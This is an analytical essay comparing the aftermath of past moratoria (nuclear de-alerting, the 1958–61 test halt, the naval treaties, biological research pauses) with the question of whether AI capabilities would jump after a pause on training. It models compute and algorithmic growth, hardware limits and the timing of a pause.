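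Blue strikes first with two missiles, aiming two warheads at each Red silo. Each silo has a 5 percent chance of surviving, so the chance that Blue destroys all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. That leaves a 40 percent chance that Red keeps at least one missile, which can hit ten Blue cities. Blue can hit Red's cities in return with its remaining 80 warheads. Kristensen and McKinzie conclude that even in this case a first strike carries an unacceptable risk.

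That argument is convincing for a government that expects peace if it holds back. A government that is sure an attack is coming might still prefer a 60 percent chance of disarming its enemy to waiting. The simulation also leaves out who starts re-alerting, how fast each side works and when the other side notices, so it tests how much a side gains by winning a re-alerting race but not whether a race would begin.

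The number of warheads per missile matters a great deal. If Blue and Red each had 100 single-warhead missiles and Blue aimed two warheads at each silo, Blue could attack only 50 of Red's silos even if it fired everything. Red would then have at least 50 missiles left, and Blue would have none.

Kristensen and McKinzie then turn to the actual forces of 2012.

| Forces in 2012 | United States | Russia |
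|---|---|---|
| Strategic warheads | 2,694 | 2,547 |
| Warheads on alert | 921 | 893 |
| Warheads needed to attack the other side's nuclear forces | 516 | 943 |
| Silo-based warheads surviving a surprise attack, with all forces off alert | 88 | 37 |
| Warheads on alert after a first phase of de-alerting | 660 | 700 |

Russia would have needed more warheads for a first strike than it had on alert, mainly because the United States had 450 missile silos. The Russian force fares worst in the fourth row, but according to a Pentagon computer model, 37 Russian warheads exploding over American cities could cause more than 115 million casualties. Kristensen and McKinzie argue that this alone would deter an attack. In their first phase of de-alerting, the two countries would remove the warheads from most Minuteman missiles and all of Russia's SS-19s. Each side would still have roughly 700 warheads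 on alert, so the step would carry little risk but leave most of the danger of a mistaken launch.

The case for taking every weapon off alert needs stronger assumptions, including that the surviving weapons are usable. The 88 American warheads would be off alert when the attack came, and crews would have to make them ready afterwards. Bailey and Barish point out that a second attack could destroy them before then. Submarines hidden at sea would have more time, if orders could still reach them.

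Another assumption is that the weapons stay spread out. Bailey and Barish warn that an enemy could use a few secretly readied weapons to destroy warheads clustered in depots. Kristensen and McKinzie discount their Livermore study because it assumes one-sided de-alerting, but this warning also applies if both sides de-alert and one cheats. Blair, who supports de-alerting, agrees that "even a few weapons" could then pose an extreme threat.

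### What happened after 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush took all US strategic bombers off alert and ordered short-range nuclear weapons off ships and attack submarines. He also stood down 450 Minuteman II missiles that were due for destruction under the first START treaty. He acted without negotiating because he thought talks would take too long. On 5 October, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev responded that Soviet bombers would stay off alert, with their weapons in depots, and that many short-range weapons would also go into storage.

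Within a few days, crews removed the Minuteman IIs' launch panels from the control centres and installed safety switches at the launch sites. They later removed the warheads and missiles, and destroyed the last silo in 1997.

No race followed, and both countries have kept their bombers off daily alert ever since. NATO also lengthened the time it would need to prepare its nuclear-capable fighter aircraft in Europe, from minutes to weeks in 1995 and to months in 2002. Kristensen and McKinzie count these among many reductions in readiness since the Cold War, none of which proved destabilising.

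The 1991 steps are good evidence that governments can take weapons off alert quickly and without a treaty. They are weaker evidence about what happens when weapons go back on alert. Bailey and Barish classify most of the American steps as permanent cuts, and eliminated missiles cannot be part of a race to re-alert. The bombers could return to alert, but the Soviet promise about them changed little because Moscow had traditionally planned to put its bombers on alert only in a crisis. Both countries also kept many missiles ready throughout, so neither faced the situation that worries opponents of de-alerting, in which all of a country's weapons are off alert and a rival may be ahead in returning its own to alert.

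China, India and Pakistan come closer to that position. Kristensen and McKinzie estimated in 2012 that none of the three had any warheads on alert, because all three stored their warheads apart from their missiles. Chinese long-range missiles stood in their silos without fuel or warheads even during the Cold War, according to an EastWest Institute report. But the report also includes a conflicting account, that China might have had 30 missiles on continuous alert, ready to fire in 20 to 30 minutes. Because these accounts conflict on whether the weapons were off alert, the Chinese case is weak evidence about what happens when a country re-alerts them.

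India and Pakistan have had the most relevant crises. They fought in 1999, massed their armies on the border in 2001–02, and attacked each other's territory in 2019 and 2025. None of these crises led to nuclear war, but it is much less clear whether either country moved warheads towards its missiles. Both arsenals were still very small in 1999.

Four crises without a known race would prove little. If one serious crisis in five led to a race, the chance of seeing none in four crises would still be 41 percent. That chance would fall below 5 percent only with 14 crises.

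The clearest recent test between the United States and Russia came in February 2022, when President Putin ordered his nuclear forces into a "special mode of combat duty" days after invading Ukraine. The US government said it saw no reason to change its own alert level. So a public announcement of higher readiness does not have to start a race, at least when the other side has hundreds of warheads ready and submarines at sea. The US government might have found it harder to wait if its missiles had been off alert.

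### Alert practice in 2026

The United States keeps nearly all of its 400 deployed Minuteman missiles, and the missiles on several submarines, ready to launch within minutes. Russia also keeps much of its land-based missile force ready. Kristensen and McKinzie estimated that about 1,940 warheads were on alert worldwide in 2012, including some British and French warheads that would take longer to launch. More recent estimates are around 2,100.

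China has moved towards higher readiness. In December 2025 the US Defense Department reported that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into new silo fields and was developing the ability to launch on warning. If that is right, China, the largest country that used to keep its warheads apart from its missiles, is abandoning the practice, and an agreement between only the United States and Russia would not cover its growing force.

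New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. Inspections had stopped in 2020, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same, but this would not have restored inspections.

The loss of inspections matters for de-alerting because Karas expected to verify warhead removal with the methods of the first START treaty, under which inspectors checked a sample of missiles. Without a treaty, both countries are also free to put more warheads on each missile. If they did, each silo would be a more tempting target, and a race to re-alert would be more dangerous.

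### What a safe return to readiness requires

The exit condition for de-alerting is that neither government can gain by being ready first. Each side therefore needs enough weapons that would survive an attack, and a way to send them orders afterward. The EastWest Institute's report points out that such forces can stay at low readiness throughout a crisis. The 18-hour gap in the earlier example then matters much less, because an attack during those hours would still bring retaliation.

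The steps back to readiness also have to be matched, visible and gradual. Suppose two countries agree to restore a tenth of their missiles at a time, and to begin each new step only after inspectors confirm that both have finished the last. If one country needs 6 hours for a step and the other needs 24, the faster one would wait 18 hours. If it broke the agreement and went one step ahead, it would ready only an extra tenth of its missiles, and its rival would know. The pauses would also give both governments repeated chances to stop.

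Blair wants a strict re-alerting protocol in place before any country moves its warheads to depots. He would also require an exact count of stored warheads, the participation of at least Britain, France and China, and depots that can withstand a small nuclear attack. Conventional forces may need limits too, since a country that had secretly begun to re-alert could use ordinary bombs to slow its rival.

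Kristensen and McKinzie suggest de-alerting gradually. The United States and Russia would begin with presidential statements and exchanges of military observers, then take some weapons off alert to gain experience with monitoring, and write a treaty only when they were ready to include all strategic forces.

Such a protocol might break down in a crisis, when it was most needed. Bailey and Barish expect that governments would then treat foreign inspectors as enemy agents and restrict their access, which would itself raise tensions. Remote sensors would be less intrusive, but a government could switch them off. Survivable forces are therefore the more important condition, because they reduce the advantage of striking first even if the agreed steps fail.

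## What happened after past technology moratoria

A moratorium is an agreed or imposed temporary halt to an activity. As with de-alerting, the worry is that one side may be ready to resume before the other. This happened in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing after a halt of almost three years.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–1961

On 22 August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to begin talks on a test ban on 31 October and to suspend American tests for a year from that date, with the possibility of extending the suspension year by year. *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle 1985), a history by a scientist who helped run the American tests, reports that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to the talks but not to a moratorium. The Soviet Union nevertheless stopped after a test on 3 November. No treaty bound either country, and France,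 which had no part in the arrangement, began testing in February 1960.

Soviet crews started digging test tunnels on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya in 1960, while test-ban talks were still under way, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Underground Nuclear Testing at Novaya Zemlya*. On 10 July 1961, Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that testing would resume that autumn. Only the physicist Andrei Sakharov openly objected, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. He argued that new tests would bring little technical gain and damage international security.

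The Office of the Historian's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61*, an American assessment from 7 September 1961, gives two main motives for the Soviet decision to resume testing. The military wanted tests for new weapons, above all missile defences, and Khrushchev wanted to look strong in the Berlin crisis. The assessment adds that Soviet leaders had probably expected the United States to resume first and take the blame. They had some reason to expect this, since Ogle recounts that the US defence secretary recommended test preparations in late July, and that in early August President Kennedy decided to prepare for underground tests while making one more attempt at a treaty.

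On 30 August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it tested two days later. By Ogle's count, it set off 45 explosions in 65 days, 14 of them above a megaton. The largest, on 30 October, had a yield of about 50 megatons, more than three times the previous record, which the United States had set in 1954. Other estimates go up to 63 megatons.

Sakharov's team built the Tsar Bomba in about four months, according to Wellerstein's *An unearthly spectacle* (2021). They had a head start from a giant casing left over from a project abandoned in the 1950s and a design principle that Soviet scientists had tested in February 1958. Both predate the moratorium, so the bomb is poor evidence that new ideas had built up during the halt. The design could have yielded 100 megatons, but Sakharov replaced uranium in the last stage with lead, which halved the yield and greatly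 reduced the fallout.

The United States had kept some ability to test underground, partly by luck. Workers at the Nevada test site had stayed busy with research on nuclear rockets, peaceful explosions and ways to detect secret tests. They carried out an underground test on 15 September, two weeks after the first Soviet explosion. But officials had held back visible preparations because these might have suggested that the United States was negotiating in bad faith. At the end of August, nobody had permission to drill new vertical shafts, and the purchase of special cable was still being planned.

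Atmospheric testing took much longer to resume. The United States had dismantled most of its Pacific test sites, and on 30 June 1961, two months before the Soviet announcement, it dissolved the task force that ran them. The Pacific tests began only in April 1962, and the high-altitude ones went badly at first. That June, controllers lost track of one missile and destroyed it and its warhead in flight, and another missile broke up about a minute after launch.

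In 1961 the Soviet Union carried out 59 tests and the United States 10. TIME's *The Atom*, a report from the period, concluded that Soviet scientists could now match almost any American warhead. Despite the delay, the United States still had many times more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. An expert panel had told Kennedy in August that there was no urgent technical need to resume testing. The pressure on him was mainly political. After three Soviet tests in five days, he announced that the United States would test again, and he asked his UN ambassador, "What choice did we have?"

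### Whether the surge was a rebound

The counts below come from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

| Country | 1957 | 1958 | 1959 | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 32 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 96 | 47 |
| Soviet Union | 16 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 59 | 79 | 0 |
| Britain | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| France | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All four | 55 | 116 | 0 | 3 | 71 | 178 | 50 |

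There were about 50 percent more nuclear tests in 1962 than in 1958, the last year before the moratorium. But the number of tests had already more than doubled between 1957 and 1958, so it might also have been high by 1962 without the moratorium.

The number of nuclear tests in 1958 is a poor guide to how many there would have been in later years without the moratorium, because both countries hurried to finish tests before the talks began. The United States carried out 37 of its 77 tests that year in Nevada during the last seven weeks before its deadline. The Soviet Union, which had stopped in March, started again on 20 September. Some of these tests would probably have taken place in 1959 without a planned halt.

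The next table therefore uses three guesses at the no-measure path. It leaves out France, which never stopped.

| Assumed course without the moratorium | Tests in 1962 | Tests from 1959 to 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at the 1957 level | 55 | 220 |
| Constant at the average of 1957 and 1958 | 86 | 342 |
| Yearly increase of 1955–1957 continues | 133 | 437 |
| What happened | 177 | 246 |

The 1962 peak is higher than in all three guesses, but the four-year total exceeds only the lowest. Testing therefore probably rebounded in its peak but not in the total number of tests. Budgets and test sites would probably have kept testing from continuing to grow by half each year, as it did from 1955 to 1957. If that growth had continued, there would have been more than 400 tests in 1962, and the actual peak would not count as a rebound.

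The Soviet Union more than made up for the halt, carrying out 138 tests in the four years when its average rate for 1957 and 1958 would have produced 100. The United States carried out 106, about half of the 218 it would have reached at its own earlier rate. Its 1962 Pacific series had a combined yield of about 40 megatons, less than that of the single Soviet bomb.

The surge in testing may also have had other causes. The Berlin crisis would have given Khrushchev a reason to test more in 1961 even without the moratorium. Both governments also knew that a treaty might soon ban atmospheric tests, so they had an incentive to finish theirs quickly. Sakharov hoped his bomb would settle so many questions that the series would be the last of its kind.

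A later Soviet moratorium ended without a surge. The Soviet Union conducted 27 tests in 1984, and Mikhail Gorbachev then declared a halt that lasted through all of 1986 (Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues, 2005, *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya*). It conducted 23 tests in 1987, 16 in 1988 and 7 in 1989. The United States had not joined the halt and kept testing at 14 to 17 a year, so it had no backlog of tests and no surprise to respond to. Relations between the two countries were also improving. The contrast suggests that much of the surge in 1961 and 1962 came from rivalry rather than from the halt, though two cases cannot prove it.

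### The readiness safeguards of 1963

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground. None of the three has tested in the atmosphere since. But the National Security Archive points out that the treaty also made underground tests routine. The United States averaged about 45 tests a year from 1964 to 1970, more than in 1957. The treaty therefore brought a lasting reduction in fallout but did little to slow weapons development.

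The US Joint Chiefs of Staff remembered 1961 and wanted protection against another sudden Soviet return. During the Senate's hearings on the treaty, they insisted on four safeguards, which the Kennedy administration accepted:

- a vigorous programme of underground tests
- strong weapons laboratories
- readiness to resume tests promptly in the atmosphere and other banned places
- the ability to monitor other countries' tests.

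For the third safeguard, the Air Force set aside aircraft to drop test bombs, collect samples and take measurements. Crews and laboratory staff occasionally rehearsed together. But as a return to atmospheric testing seemed less likely, the programme could no longer compete for funding. It effectively ended in 1975, when the Air Force withdrew its support and President Ford deleted the word "promptly" from the safeguard.

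The colleagues who finished Ogle's book after his death added their own conclusion that a country can resume testing quickly only if it keeps the necessary people and equipment in use on closely related work. They opposed a complete test ban, so they had an interest in showing that a halt is dangerous, but the history supports them on this point. Nevada had such work during the moratorium and was ready within two weeks, while the Pacific sites had none and needed almost eight months.

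Readiness to resume can help a moratorium last, because a rival gains less from breaking it if the other side can follow at once. But it can also look like a plan to leave, so American officials avoided visible preparations for nuclear tests in 1961. The 1963 safeguards partly avoided this problem because the Senate discussed them in public and they applied to a treaty that both sides had already signed.

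### The battleship limits of 1922–1936

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning or building battleships that none of them could easily afford. The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 stopped nearly all new construction for ten years, and a second treaty in 1930 extended the halt to the end of 1936. The Washington treaty also limited each new battleship to 35,000 tons and capped the replacement fleets at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 tons for Japan, with lower caps for France and Italy.

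The table shows how many battleships and battlecruisers (faster ships with thinner armour) the three largest navies began to build.

| Country | 1919–1921 | 1922–1936 | 1937–1941 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 0 | 10 |
| Britain | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Japan | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| All three, average per year | 7.0 | 0.1 | 4.4 |

Under the limits, the three navies' combined battleship tonnage fell from about 1.4 million in 1922 to about 1.2 million in 1936. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day after the halt on building expired.

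But battleship construction did not rebound to its old pace. The 21 ships begun from 1919 to 1921 would have displaced roughly 860,000 tons in total. The three navies finished only two of them as battleships and turned four into aircraft carriers. Of the 22 begun from 1937 to 1941, they finished 18 as battleships, totaling about 740,000 tons. Budget cuts might have stopped some of the earlier ships even without a treaty.

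The largest new ships exceeded anything built before. Japan's *Yamato* displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns, while the treaty had allowed 16-inch guns at most. But Britain and Japan had both been designing ships with 18-inch guns in 1921, so such ships would probably have appeared in the 1920s without the limits.

The halt also left British firms with few orders for battleships. They lost much of their capacity to make thick armour and heavy gun mountings, which slowed the return to battleship construction after 1936.

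Total naval growth was far larger than the growth in battleships, but the approach of war explains it better than the end of the treaty limits. In 1934 the US Congress authorised a fleet up to the treaty limits, which the navy had not yet filled. Congress raised the authorised size by about 20 percent in May 1938. The largest increase, about 70 percent, came in July 1940, weeks after Germany defeated France and more than three years after the limits expired. If the treaties had created a backlog of shipbuilding, the largest increase should have come sooner.

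The two explanations are hard to separate completely because the same rivalry ended the treaty and led to the war. Japan announced in December 1934 that it would leave, as its government turned towards expansion in Asia. The Soviet Union similarly ended its test moratorium during the Berlin crisis. Governments often abandon a moratorium when they have new reasons to want the forbidden activity, so a surge may follow even if the pause did not contribute to it.

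### Pauses in biological research

Research moratoria have usually ended in regulation rather than a return to unrestricted research. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked scientists worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The committee, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread antibiotic resistance or genes from cancer-causing viruses.

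The halt was voluntary and lasted about seven months. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety measures that matched the estimated risk of each experiment, but they continued to rule out the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them a few years later, after experiments had shown little sign of the feared dangers.

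Research then grew fast, and by 1978 scientists had made human insulin in bacteria. Despite this growth, no known epidemic has come from the experiments. The guidelines may have contributed to this mild outcome. The original risk may also have been smaller than scientists had feared, in which case the outcome is weak evidence about how to end a pause on something truly dangerous. The pause also lasted only seven months, which left little time for a backlog to build up.

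Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and the dispute over it is mostly about experiments that could make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. In January 2012 influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on work with more transmissible bird flu, but it lasted a year. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding such experiments with influenza and with the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. The funding pause halted 21 projects, but NIH later allowed 10 of them to continue.

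The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review, in which a panel had to weigh the risks and benefits of a proposed experiment before the health department could fund it. Only a handful of projects went through this review in the next five years, so there was no visible surge. Critics thought the rules covered too few experiments, so the small number of reviews is weak evidence that little risky work took place. The pause also applied only to US funding, and there is no reliable count of such work in private or foreign laboratories.

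Restrictions returned on 5 May 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was in place, and to end it in countries such as China. NIH suspended dozens of projects that summer, including some on tuberculosis. The White House science office had 120 days to write the new policy but missed the September deadline, so the suspension had no fixed end.

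### A search for catch-up growth

A few famous moratoria may not be typical. Jeffrey Heninger looked for cases more systematically in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023). If a pause creates an overhang, meaning that improvements in a technology's inputs build up unused, progress should jump back to its old trend after the pause ends.

Heninger used two collections of data. One has 135 entries, most of which track the cost and output of a technology over time. The other has 21 case studies of technical progress, mostly based on record performance. He searched several hundred graphs for steady growth, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend. When he found this pattern, he checked whether something outside the technology had caused the pause and whether better inputs had caused the jump.

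The closest example of snap-back was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, while engineers kept improving aircraft engines. Jet engines became widely available to private buyers only after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and speeds rose very fast for two years, but they did not quite reach the old trend before progress paused again. Few people were spending money on record attempts, so a more important technology might have used the new engines sooner.

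Progress in optical cables fits the snap-back pattern better, but it stalled for technical reasons rather than because of an outside ban or war. The next generation needed three technical changes at once, and progress jumped when engineers had made all three. Heninger also considered Prohibition in the United States, from 1920 to 1933. He could not find comparable production costs, but people drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that costs fell suddenly.

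He offers three reasons why catch-up growth is rare.

Heninger argues that governments seldom reverse a ban completely, because the people who won it are usually still active when it is due to end, while the industry that opposed it has become weaker. He cites recombinant DNA research, where the rules are still stricter than before 1974. He describes the 1974 measure as a ban on all such experiments, although the Berg committee asked scientists to put off only some of them. His point still holds, because guidelines replaced the halt.

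The second reason is that money and skilled people leave. Investors move their money elsewhere once they think a field may stay restricted. Investors might return quickly after a ban ends, but students who chose other careers will not.

The third is that demand for the inputs falls. If a banned technology accounted for much of the demand for a component, makers of that component have less reason to improve it. Battleships were the main use for the thickest armour, and Britain's armour industry shrank when orders stopped. By contrast, very few jet engines go into fast cars, so the war's effect on car racing did not slow jet engine development.

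In reply to the survey, one reader proposed the naval treaties as a counterexample. Aircraft improved greatly while the limits were in force, and the United States built more than 100 aircraft carriers during the war, most of them small. By the reader's rough count, American carrier strength grew about eightfold. Heninger saw a possible catch-up in the total tonnage of the American fleet and perhaps the Italian one, but not in those of the other great powers. He then rejected the data because they mixed warships with supply vessels and were in places wrong by a factor of ten.

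Even with good data, the example would be doubtful. The treaties had limited carriers without stopping them, and the United States had seven large ones when it entered the war. A naval historian in the same discussion argued that the country would never have built so many more without the war. Better aircraft explain why the navy chose carriers over battleships, a real effect of improved inputs, but not why it built so many ships in total.

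Searching by the shape of a curve also has limits. Most technologies in the two collections never had a pause with an outside cause, so their graphs can't show what follows one. AI Impacts describes only a few such pauses that later ended, and one of them, in land speed records, led to partial catch-up. The survey is good evidence that this pattern is rare in the history of technology, but much weaker evidence about how often it follows a pause that governments fully lift.

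Heninger's first reason has a similar limit. If bans rarely end completely, few technologies get the chance to catch up, but this does not make a jump unlikely when a ban does end. The search could also miss a surge in activity that no cost or performance curve records, such as the nuclear tests of 1961 and 1962. Yearly test counts had grown steadily before testing halted for political reasons, and they then reached a new peak. Listing the pauses first and then checking what followed each would be more informative, though rival powers have agreed to pause few important technologies.

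## Whether AI capabilities would jump after a pause

Catch-up growth is rare in the history of technology, but several inputs to AI could keep improving during a pause. Developers train an AI model by running a huge number of calculations on text and other data. A pause would stop the largest training runs, but chipmakers might still make better chips, researchers might find ways to train with fewer calculations, and investors might keep paying for data centres. The overhang argument against a pause is that developers could use all these improvements at once when it ended. Models might then advance within months by as much as they would otherwise have advanced in years, and society would have less time to adapt.

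### A three-year pause in numbers

Effective compute is the number of calculations in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A method that needs half as many calculations for the same result doubles effective compute.

Suppose that for three years nobody trains a model more capable than today's. If chips' computing power per dollar grows 1.4-fold each year, it will be about 2.7 times as high after the pause. If algorithmic efficiency keeps rising sixfold a year, it will grow 216-fold. A developer that then spent as much on a training run as before the pause would have nearly 600 times as much effective compute (2.7 × 216). If the pause slowed research so that efficiency only doubled each year, the increase would be about 22-fold.

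All of these growth rates are assumptions. The sixfold rate is an estimate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025), and the twofold rate is a guess at how research might go under a pause. The figure for chips may be slightly high. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective a year. Using that rate would lower the two jumps to about 475-fold and 18-fold.

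In the example, spending on each training run also stays constant. But companies might keep building data centres to serve customers with existing models. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Three more years at that rate would make it 27 times as large, and some developers could use much of the new hardware for training.

For comparison with these jumps, suppose there were no pause and developers quadrupled the computing power they used each year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025. If algorithmic gains were sixfold a year, effective compute would grow 24-fold a year.

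| Yearly growth during the pause | Jump after three years | Equivalent progress without a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware 1.4-fold, algorithms twofold | 22-fold | 1.0 years |
| Hardware 1.4-fold, algorithms sixfold | 600-fold | 2.0 years |
| Hardware threefold, algorithms twofold | 216-fold | 1.7 years |
| Hardware threefold, algorithms sixfold | 5,800-fold | 2.7 years |

Three years without a pause would bring a gain of about 13,800-fold, which is larger than any of these jumps. Capabilities would therefore snap back only part of the way, staying between three months and two years behind where they would have been without the pause. A rebound could happen only if the pause made something worse, for instance by setting off a race among developers who all resume on the same day.

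### Limits on catching up

Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023) divides the dispute into four questions: whether a developer that resumed training would catch up or only continue at its old rate, whether the restrictions would end suddenly, how AI progress affects further AI progress, and how bad it is for progress to come late but fast.

Stein-Perlman expects the amount of catching up after a pause to fall somewhere between the two extremes. Hardware is one limit on catching up. Bigger data centres take longer to build, according to Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, and investors prefer to expand in steps so that they can check the returns.

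Renting existing chips is faster. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, out of 12 to 16 million in operation worldwide. If it had rented all the other AI chips, its supply would have grown seven- to ninefold. The five developers with the most computing power together used less than half of the total, so they could have expanded only two- to threefold if they had all tried at once. The supply of chips left to rent may shrink. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and Epoch AI expects the two companies' share of the world's chips to rise.

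Researchers also need large training runs to find out which ideas work. Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a technique that reduces a model's memory use. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so its value became clear only as models grew. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the pattern with a hypothetical method that improves efficiency by 10 percent in a small training run and fourfold in one 100,000 times as large. During a pause, researchers might collect many such ideas without learning which were useful. They would have to test them afterwards, which would make the jump in capabilities more gradual.

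Smaller experiments need computing power too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If a pause cut research compute to a tenth and left labour unchanged, progress would slow to 0.1^0.45, or about 35 percent, of its old speed. A sixfold yearly gain would become 6^0.35, or slightly less than twofold. A pause that removed nine-tenths of the hardware for experiments would therefore lead to roughly the 22-fold jump in the example. A pause that banned only the final, largest training runs would leave research close to its old speed, and the 600-fold jump would be more realistic.

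Some researchers think algorithmic progress depends even more strongly on computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In this model, growth in task length is proportional to growth in computing power, because investment in computing also drives algorithmic progress. Freezing computing power would therefore stop algorithmic progress too, and hardly any unused algorithms would build up. But the model assumes that AI cannot speed up software progress without more hardware, and many people worry that it could do so during a pause that does not restrict research.

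Developers might also lose staff and money. Stein-Perlman points out that progress brings revenue, attracts investors and keeps researchers from quitting. A company that had sold the same model for three years might restart with a smaller team that had no recent experience of large training runs.

### How suddenly a pause might end

Restrictions produce a jump only if they end suddenly or developers evade them. A law might expire on a set date, or a court might strike it down. A government might repeal it out of alarm at an impressive foreign model, similar to the alarm the Soviet satellite Sputnik caused in the United States in 1957. Even a sensible condition for ending the restrictions can produce a jump if they all end on the day it is met.

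Stein-Perlman prefers a ceiling that rises gradually, or one that is later replaced by safety audits of each training run. In the example, a ceiling on effective compute that rose 24-fold a year would produce no jump, and the pause would only delay progress. But regulators would have to keep developers three years behind where they would have been without the measure for as long as the ceiling lasted. If regulators instead spread a jump worth two years of progress evenly over three years, while ordinary progress continued, developers would make five years of progress in three.

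Restrictions on AI training get easier to evade with time. A government can find the few companies able to train a model with 10²⁶ calculations, but far more companies could manage 10²⁰. If only one country restricts training, companies may move abroad, or foreign rivals may overtake them until the government gives up the restriction.

### AI that does AI research

AI already does part of the work of improving AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier (AP, 2026). METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because Anthropic also gave its researchers more computing power to match their higher output. Outsiders can't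 easily settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

During a pause, researchers have to work with the models they already have, so algorithms improve more slowly than they would have with increasingly capable AI assistants. That makes full catch-up less likely, as Stein-Perlman argues. But once the pause ends, the first stronger model speeds up work on the next one. If it doubled the speed of research, a sixfold yearly gain would become 36-fold. Without a pause, developers would have had the same help at the same level of capability, but capabilities would have risen more slowly, leaving time to examine each model before it helped build its successor.

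AI assistants may also make it easier to restart after losing staff. In 2023, a developer that lost half its researchers would have lost about half its ability to do research. Now, a developer that resumes with fewer people could have AI do more of the work, if it still has enough chips.

### Whether late but fast progress is worse

Some simple arithmetic shows what this last crux depends on. Suppose that N years of ordinary progress separate today's models from dangerous ones. Without a pause, society has N years to prepare. With a three-year pause and then a jump worth J years, it has three years with today's models, followed by N − J years of ordinary progress. If a paused year is worth a fraction w of an ordinary year for preparation, the pause helps when

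3w + N − J > N, or w > J/3

After the 600-fold jump, which is worth two years, the pause has helped if a paused year was worth more than two-thirds of an ordinary year. After the 22-fold jump, a paused year only has to be worth more than one-third of an ordinary year. If capabilities catch up fully, it has to be worth more than an ordinary year.

The value of a year's pause depends on the work to be done in it. Governments can write laws and companies can protect their models against theft without having stronger models. Researchers who want to know how a more capable model might deceive its developers may need such a model to study. Stein-Perlman therefore considers time more valuable shortly before dangerous models arrive, when people can better see what those models will be like. The danger is greatest if the jump after a pause takes developers past the dangerous level, because nobody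 would have studied the models in between.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom also favours a late pause in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He counts only the interests of people alive today. In his simplest calculation, they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and about 1,400 years if it arrived safely and ended death from ageing and disease. On these figures, building it raises their life expectancy unless the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. Delay is still worthwhile as long as safety research lowers the risk fast enough to outweigh the deaths that occur in the meantime. In many versions of his model, the best plan is to develop a very capable system quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. A brief pause would also leave a smaller overhang, about fivefold after six months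 at 24-fold growth a year.

Critics object that Bostrom leaves out future generations, who would never exist if humanity died out. Counting them could justify a long delay for even a small reduction in risk. Many people alive today also care about more than their own lifespan. And the plan requires developers to stop at the right moment, which is hard when progress is accelerating and several competitors are close together. Bostrom himself warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

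### Objections to the overhang argument

Stein-Perlman calls the common claim that slowing AI would only cause faster progress later "far too strong". Some measures build up very little potential for rapid progress after they end. If a tax makes chips more expensive, developers buy fewer of them, and ending the tax does not produce the missing chips. Measures that slow the spread of ideas are similar. The claim applies best to limits on training, because these leave the inputs available.

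Another objection is that a pause would weaken demand for these inputs, as the end of battleship orders weakened Britain's armour industry. This effect may be modest for AI chips. The five largest developers used less than half of the world's AI computing power in 2025, and much of the demand came from elsewhere, such as advertising systems, smaller developers and cloud customers. People would also keep using existing models. A ban on training would probably slow investment in chips but not stop it.

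Opponents of a pause sometimes expect developers to put their idle staff to work on algorithms, which would speed up research. Stein-Perlman doubts this, because a company that could easily have made faster algorithmic progress would already have done so. One reply is that companies had less reason to save computing power while they could buy more. Both sides may be partly right, but research at its old speed can still create a large overhang, as it does in the example.

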